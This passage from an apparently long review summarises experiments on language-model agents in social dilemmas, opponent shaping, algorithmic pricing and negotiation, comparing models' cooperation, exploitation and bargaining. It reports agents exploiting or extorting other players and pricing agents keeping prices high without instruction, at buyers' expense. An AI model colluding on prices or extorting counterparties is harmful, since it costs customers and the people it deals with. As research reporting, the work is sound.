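|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Changing the size of the payoffs affected every model, and Grok 4.20 went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave with another.

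At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the models could plausibly have misunderstood the payoffs, which the prompts presented as penalties in a criminal interrogation. At the original scale, defecting led to a penalty of 0 or 6, and cooperating led to a penalty of 2 or 10. A player who mistook these penalties for rewards would get more by cooperating whatever its partner did, so a selfish player who made this mistake would always cooperate. The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged the mistake because they included an instruction to maximise a reward. Some of the cooperation in these games may therefore have been selfish play based on a misreading of the payoffs.

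The models also didn't play much like textbook reciprocators. Most sequences of moves matched none of the four rules Han and colleagues looked for: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. About 95 percent of the sequences they labelled tit-for-tat only resembled it. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, which suggests habit rather than reciprocity.

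### Changes that should make a difference

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a group game like the climate negotiations described earlier. Six players start with 40 units each and must together contribute 120 over ten rounds or risk losing whatever they have left, so a fair share is 20 units. When the risk of loss is below one half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes.

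The researchers first had each of five models play with copies of itself at levels of risk from zero to 100 percent. Four of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, contributed close to the fair share at every level of risk above zero. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, although this cost them money and helped nobody. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the groups of people reached the target at a 90 percent risk and none did at 10 percent.

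The standard prompt never told the models what to aim for. Under a neutrally worded version that said only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, but Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7. Even with this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at a 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini gave about 20 at both. Caution can't explain contributions when there is no risk, though a very cautious player might give the same amount at 10 and 90 percent.

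In separate questions during the game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

Huynh and colleagues then paired each model with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the optimal play was to contribute the fair share, which most models tended to do anyway. The table shows the models' average total contributions with partners who always gave nothing and with partners who always gave the maximum. In both cases the models' own contributions could not affect the result, so the best reply was to give nothing.

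| Model | Partners give nothing | Partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

A player who doesn't know that its partners follow a script may have good reason to contribute at first. But Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving large amounts after the result was certain. The other three almost stopped at that point, so they responded to their partners in a simple way. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to fully exploiting unconditional cooperators, and it also gave only about half the fair share when playing with five copies of Grok 4.20.

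Models that cooperate with copies of themselves may still fail when grouped with other models. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. When a Qwen3 235B player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3 235B usually contributed nothing in the last round and the players' fair shares added up to exactly the target.

Huynh and colleagues used these results to simulate which models would spread if players copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3 235B, which gave less than its partners. At a 90 percent risk, groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, when the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured Gemini, which gave exactly its share. Extortioners, like Qwen3 235B, did best in very small populations.

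### Training models on their payoffs

All the models so far were fixed while they played. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* instead trained models on their payoffs, using a method called ShapeLLM. The paper used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, and limited its answers to a single word or letter, so it could not reason in writing before it moved.

A naive learner saw the rules and the last round, and changed its parameters after every 20-round match to raise its own payoff. The shaper faced the same learner for five matches in a row. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, and changed its parameters only after the fifth match, to raise its total payoff over all five.

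The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 and 2.86 |

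In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended with 0.10. This is far below P, which is 1 here, so it is exploitation rather than extortion in the strict sense. With these payoffs, even the greediest extortioner would earn less than 3.67. The shaper earned more by first cooperating less, then holding steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally almost never cooperating. M-FOS exploited slow learners in a similar way.

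To check whether the shaper's extra information was enough to explain its advantage, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in each match. Both learners still ended at 1.00. The shaper also succeeded against learners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, while the naive learner's settings stayed almost the same. Without such adjustments, a shaper might do worse against an unfamiliar learner.

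It's also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. A model that reasons before each move might detect that it earns almost nothing and stop cooperating. An opponent also can't retrain a released model with fixed parameters during a game, although the model's developer might later train it on records of its interactions. Fixed parameters don't fully protect a model, though, since an opponent could extort Weis and colleagues' networks within a single match by exploiting how they responded.

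The same method produced good outcomes for both players when the shaper's own payoffs favored such outcomes. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on the safe but worse outcome, while a shaper led the learner to the better one every time. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 without changing the learner's payoffs. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return.

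The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper would then do best to cooperate whatever the learner did, and the learner would do best to defect. McAvoy and colleagues found the same weakness in players who tried only to raise the joint payoff. A player that aims for a good result for both can therefore still be exploited if its cooperation doesn't depend on what the other player does.

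The ShapeLLM experiments did not include a defence against shaping. A learner could simply defect whenever its average payoff falls below P, which would have prevented most of the loss in the prisoner's dilemma. This rule would not stop strict extortion, because the victim still earns more than P. Resisting strict extortion requires a player to turn down an immediate gain, as unbending strategies do, and training a learner only to raise its own payoff gives it no incentive to do so. Two shapers might push each other toward cooperation, as some of the learning-aware agents in the previous section did, but the experiments never paired two shapers.

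## AI systems dealing with people and with each other

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who could learn, how long a match lasted and what each player could see. Outside the laboratory, these conditions depend on the product, the contract and the market. The table compares three kinds of dealings on the five conditions that matter most in the models.

| Condition | A person and a chatbot | Two pricing programs | Two negotiating agents |
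|---|---|---|---|
| Who adapts | The person; the model within a conversation, and between versions if its developer retrains it | Usually both, continuously | Both during the negotiation, and their owners afterwards |
| Who can commit | The developer, until the next version | Either seller, by fixing its program's rule | Either owner, through the agent's instructions |
| Can the weaker side leave? | Usually, unless an employer or public office chose the system | Rarely, because rivals share a market | Yes, by giving up the deal |
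| Is past conduct visible? | The model's in part, the person's only if the system keeps records | Yes, where prices are public | Often not |
| Does the same pair meet again? | Often | Yes, for years | Sometimes only once |

A single design choice can turn a long repeated game into a series of separate short ones. If a chatbot remembers nothing between conversations, a user can break an agreement, close the window and start again with a clean record. Even if the two meet every day, the chatbot can retaliate only until the current conversation ends.

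### A fixed model and a retrained one

A released model with fixed parameters resembles the extortioner that Press and Dyson described as having "gone to lunch", leaving its strategy fixed. The model may respond to a refusal within the conversation, but that refusal will not change how it treats the next user.

If the developer later retrains the model on its conversations, users can change it by refusing its terms, but each user has little reason to refuse. With a three-to-one extortioner, a user who refuses loses 0.91 points a round. If the model has a million users and each refusal moves its terms a millionth of the way toward a fair split, that user gains back about a millionth of a point a round. Every user would gain 1.09 points a round if enough of them refused, so the users face a social dilemma among themselves.

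Retraining also lets users shape the model. If the developer retrains it only to score higher against its current users, it becomes a naive learner, like the small language model that a shaper taught to accept 0.10 a round. One customer supplies too little data to shape the model, but a company that ran thousands of accounts with the same tactics might supply enough, unless the developer noticed the pattern and filtered out the data.

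### People exploit machines that always cooperate

In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played one-round games with either a human or an AI. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Second players returned a human's trust 75 percent of the time and an AI's trust 34 percent of the time. They had expected about the same cooperation from both, so the gap doesn't come from distrust. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 49 percent of the time with humans and 36 percent with the AI.

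This behaviour is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated as much with the AI as with humans. Participants in the United States felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines, while those in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT had taken over their partner's decisions. They found no such drop when people were unsure whether they faced a human or a model.

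Always cooperating is a poor way for a machine to win people's cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of language-model agent with 1,152 people in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas that had a new partner and a short chat in every round. Selfish agents pursued their own payoff, cooperative agents tried to help the person, and fair agents balanced both interests with a slight preference for their own. People who knew they faced a machine cooperated with the fair agents about as much as people did with each other. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish and cooperative agents, although the cooperative agents almost never defected.

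The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that breaking promises helps. The agents also couldn't use retaliation to get people to cooperate, because partners changed every round. Participants' cooperation was most closely associated with how much they thought other participants were cooperating.

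Instructions that make a model agreeable can have a similar drawback. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that agreeableness affected cooperation more than any other personality trait. Earlier models became more cooperative but easier to exploit, while later ones cooperated more selectively, especially with exploitative opponents.

### People in repeated games with language models

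Players can retaliate when the same pair plays several rounds. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4, a model from 2023, in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. When GPT-4 faced a program that defected once and then always cooperated, it defected in all nine remaining rounds and scored 90 to the program's 10. If it had cooperated in those rounds, it would have scored 72 and the program 82.

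GPT-4 was unforgiving, and it profited because the program it played against never retaliated. Defecting is also the equilibrium when both players know which round is last. GPT-4 started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player might make mistakes.

They then had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. For some participants, GPT-4 first had to predict the person's next move. This raised mutual cooperation slightly, but the participants' average scores hardly changed. The effect was larger in a game where the two players had to coordinate on one of two options but preferred different ones.

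*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and matches with no known last round. Its 234 participants played seven matches with δ = 0.8 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. The table shows how often the participants cooperated.

| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each match | 84% |
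| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | about 8 points lower than with GPT-5.2 |

The gap between human and AI partners was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches. When they could chat, people therefore cooperated with the AI at least as much as with each other. No group played another person without chat, so we can't tell whether people would cooperate less with a silent AI than with a silent human.

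GPT-5.2 played much like tit-for-tat and cooperated in the first round of at least nine matches out of ten. With these payoffs, a person who always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages 30 a round, while one who always defects averages 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 17 = 21. Defecting therefore left people worse off in the long run, but when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

Participants also seemed to use different strategies with AI and human partners. When they could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 percent with a human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with humans but was absent with the AI. These estimates are uncertain because people whose partner rarely defects have few chances to show whether they would retaliate. The same lack of defections lets unconditional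 cooperation spread by chance in a population of tit-for-tat players. If many users really are no longer ready to retaliate, a developer could make a later version of its model less cooperative and meet little resistance at first.

### When cooperation means higher prices

So far, cooperation has been good for everyone in the game. Now suppose two sellers compete for 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to €10 for one item that costs nothing to make. Each seller charges either €10 or €6. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers, and if the prices are equal, each seller gets 50.

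Each seller earns €500 if both charge €10 and €300 if both charge €6. If only one charges €6, that seller earns €600 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging €10 is cooperation, and two tit-for-tat sellers can sustain it if δ is at least one third. The result is fair and efficient between the sellers, but buyers pay €400 more in total than they would if both sellers charged €6. In a real market, some buyers would also not buy at the higher price, so buyers would lose more than the sellers gain.

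In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense, without being told to. The programs learned to retaliate against a price cut with a temporary price war, then forgive it by gradually returning to high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes two practical barriers for such programs: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

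Later work found that the result depends on how much the programs explore, their settings, the market and whether both sellers use the same algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, review this work and add a large test. They paired seven other learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where all buyers choose the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, prices had fallen to near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was an algorithm called UCB, which favours prices whose profit is still uncertain. Two copies of it kept prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

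However, markets can take a long time to become competitive. When neither program used its rival's prices to learn, the typical market took about 600,000 periods, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because researchers seldom see the software. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work showing that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace, so many sellers there are already competing against programs. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations and used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which ones had adopted pricing software. In areas with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted it. This fits the theory that competition weakens when pricing programs face each other, but it doesn't show whether the programs had learned to retaliate.

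Language models can skip the long training. Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can keep prices high or compete them down, depending on how a seller sets it up. When two agents each set one price every period after seeing raw market data from recent periods, including the rival's prices, they kept prices high, even in the market where most other algorithms had competed them down. Two agents that saw only a summary of the history and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price.

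Mixed pairs could also keep prices above cost. In one pattern, an agent of the first type set a high price, and its rival learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally lowered its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Customers can end up paying more without any agreement between the agents, so reading the agents' instructions may not reveal the problem.

### Does the stronger negotiator take more?

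Negotiation is closer to the question of extortion, because the parties can split the same gain in many ways. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of model strength in trades of real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals in the market whose deals were honored. In two parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

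For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for.

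*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that more capable agents earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers, both between model families and between model sizes. The largest of these comparisons, Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), complicates this finding. It ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't.

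Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got a larger share of the gains. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. Across companies, more capable models did not always get more. Google's best model got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, but Alibaba's highly capable Qwen model got only 27 percent as a seller. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

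The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the two sides' announced patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split, far more than the choice of model did. This agrees with bargaining theory, in which the more patient player gets more. But a firm can tell its agent to act more patient than the firm is. In the experiment, both agents knew each other's stated patience. In practice, a firm can claim any level of patience, so the other side has reason to doubt the claim. If both firms give such instructions, the only effect may be more delay. The agents already took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

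Better information gave the agents little bargaining power. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in sales where only one side knew a key fact, and with every model the uninformed side got more of the gains. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 buyers finished ahead of sellers by 41 percent of the total gain, and GPT-5.5 buyers by 19 percent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests a reason. Its agents could work out the other side's priorities but did not use this knowledge to get better terms, and sellers made concessions without getting enough in return. A shaper, by contrast, profits by using what it learns about the other player.

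Tough bargaining can also lose deals. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), GPT-4o agents negotiated the sale of a laptop. When only the seller could improve its approach between negotiations, it got a larger share, but many negotiations with a ten-turn limit ended without a deal. When both could improve, the results were more balanced and fewer negotiations failed. Each setting had only 20 negotiations, so the evidence is weak.

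Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. In a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals, but dominant agents got more from each one. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, the warm agents earned more overall. As in Axelrod's tournaments, agents could do well in total without outscoring their opponents.

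### Remedies that change the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to help language models cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation they achieved, with the last column giving the result after a simulation in which users moved toward the models that scored best.

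| Conditions | All six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no remedy | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with each partner's recent record | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

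In theory, all these remedies can support full cooperation, so the large differences come from how the models used them. Contracts and mediators did best, but contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and everyone must trust the mediator to play for them. Both could also help sellers fix prices, which is why competition law restricts agreements between competitors.

### Changing partners and sharing records

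The freedom to leave limits what an extortioner can demand. Suppose a victim with discount factor δ = 0.99 stops dealing with a three-to-one extortioner and earns 1 per round until it finds a fair partner. The victim gains by leaving if the search takes no more than about 78 rounds, the same limit as for holding out. Unlike holding out, leaving works even if the extortioner never changes.

Being able to leave a partner doesn't prevent extortion if only the stronger side can do it. In the experiment described earlier, extortion was far more common among people who could replace their partners. *Project Deal* suggests another limit. Its agents could deal with anyone in the market, but the people with weaker agents didn't know they were losing money, so they had no reason to look for better agents.

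There is little evidence about how AI agents choose partners by past conduct. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), an early experiment on partner choice, tested the effect of personality instead. Agents chose partners with personalities like their own less often than expected by chance.

Shared records should let agents punish a player who has cheated somebody else. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the models defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so they did not reward a good record. More detailed records made matters worse. The models might do better with a simple summary, or with training on how to use a record, but the main comparison included neither.

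Records can also help the stronger side. In the trust game of D'Arcangelo and colleagues, people got more than the mutual-cooperation payoff only when their partners could see their full record. Visible prices similarly help sellers, because a seller can retaliate only against price cuts it notices.

### Refusal policies and varied training

An agent could follow a fixed rule for when to refuse a deal, the simplest being to reject any deal that loses money. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind for weaker models. It would have blocked the loss-making contracts in their experiment, but it would not stop strict extortion.

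A stronger policy would refuse some profitable deals to make greed unprofitable, as unbending strategies do. Programs may be better suited to this than people. Anwar and Georgalos's participants carried out their threats to punish in only about half of the cases where their partner defected, while GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people did. But GPT-5.2 was responding to plain defection rather than extortion. The case for refusing extortion still rests mainly on Chen and Fu's calculations and simulations, and it applies only to extortioners that adapt.

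The other side must also learn about the policy before it can respond to it. A developer could publish the policy, and anyone with access to the model could test whether the model follows it. An opponent with the same access could practise against the model thousands of times and look for cases that the policy doesn't cover. A published policy is therefore safer if it still works when the opponent knows it exactly, as a zero-determinant strategy does.

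Training against varied opponents has more direct support, but only from small networks. Training in mixed groups led learning-aware agents to cooperate, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce one of the results. Such training also made Weis and colleagues' networks adaptable enough to be extorted. A varied group should therefore include players that exploit adaptation, so that agents can learn to resist them. The ShapeLLM experiments trained a language model against only one kind of opponent at a time, so they don't show whether variety would protect it.

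Differences in sellers' pricing software may not protect customers, because agents that learn to cooperate with many kinds of rivals could still keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that mixed pairs of agents sometimes kept prices high without being trained to do so.
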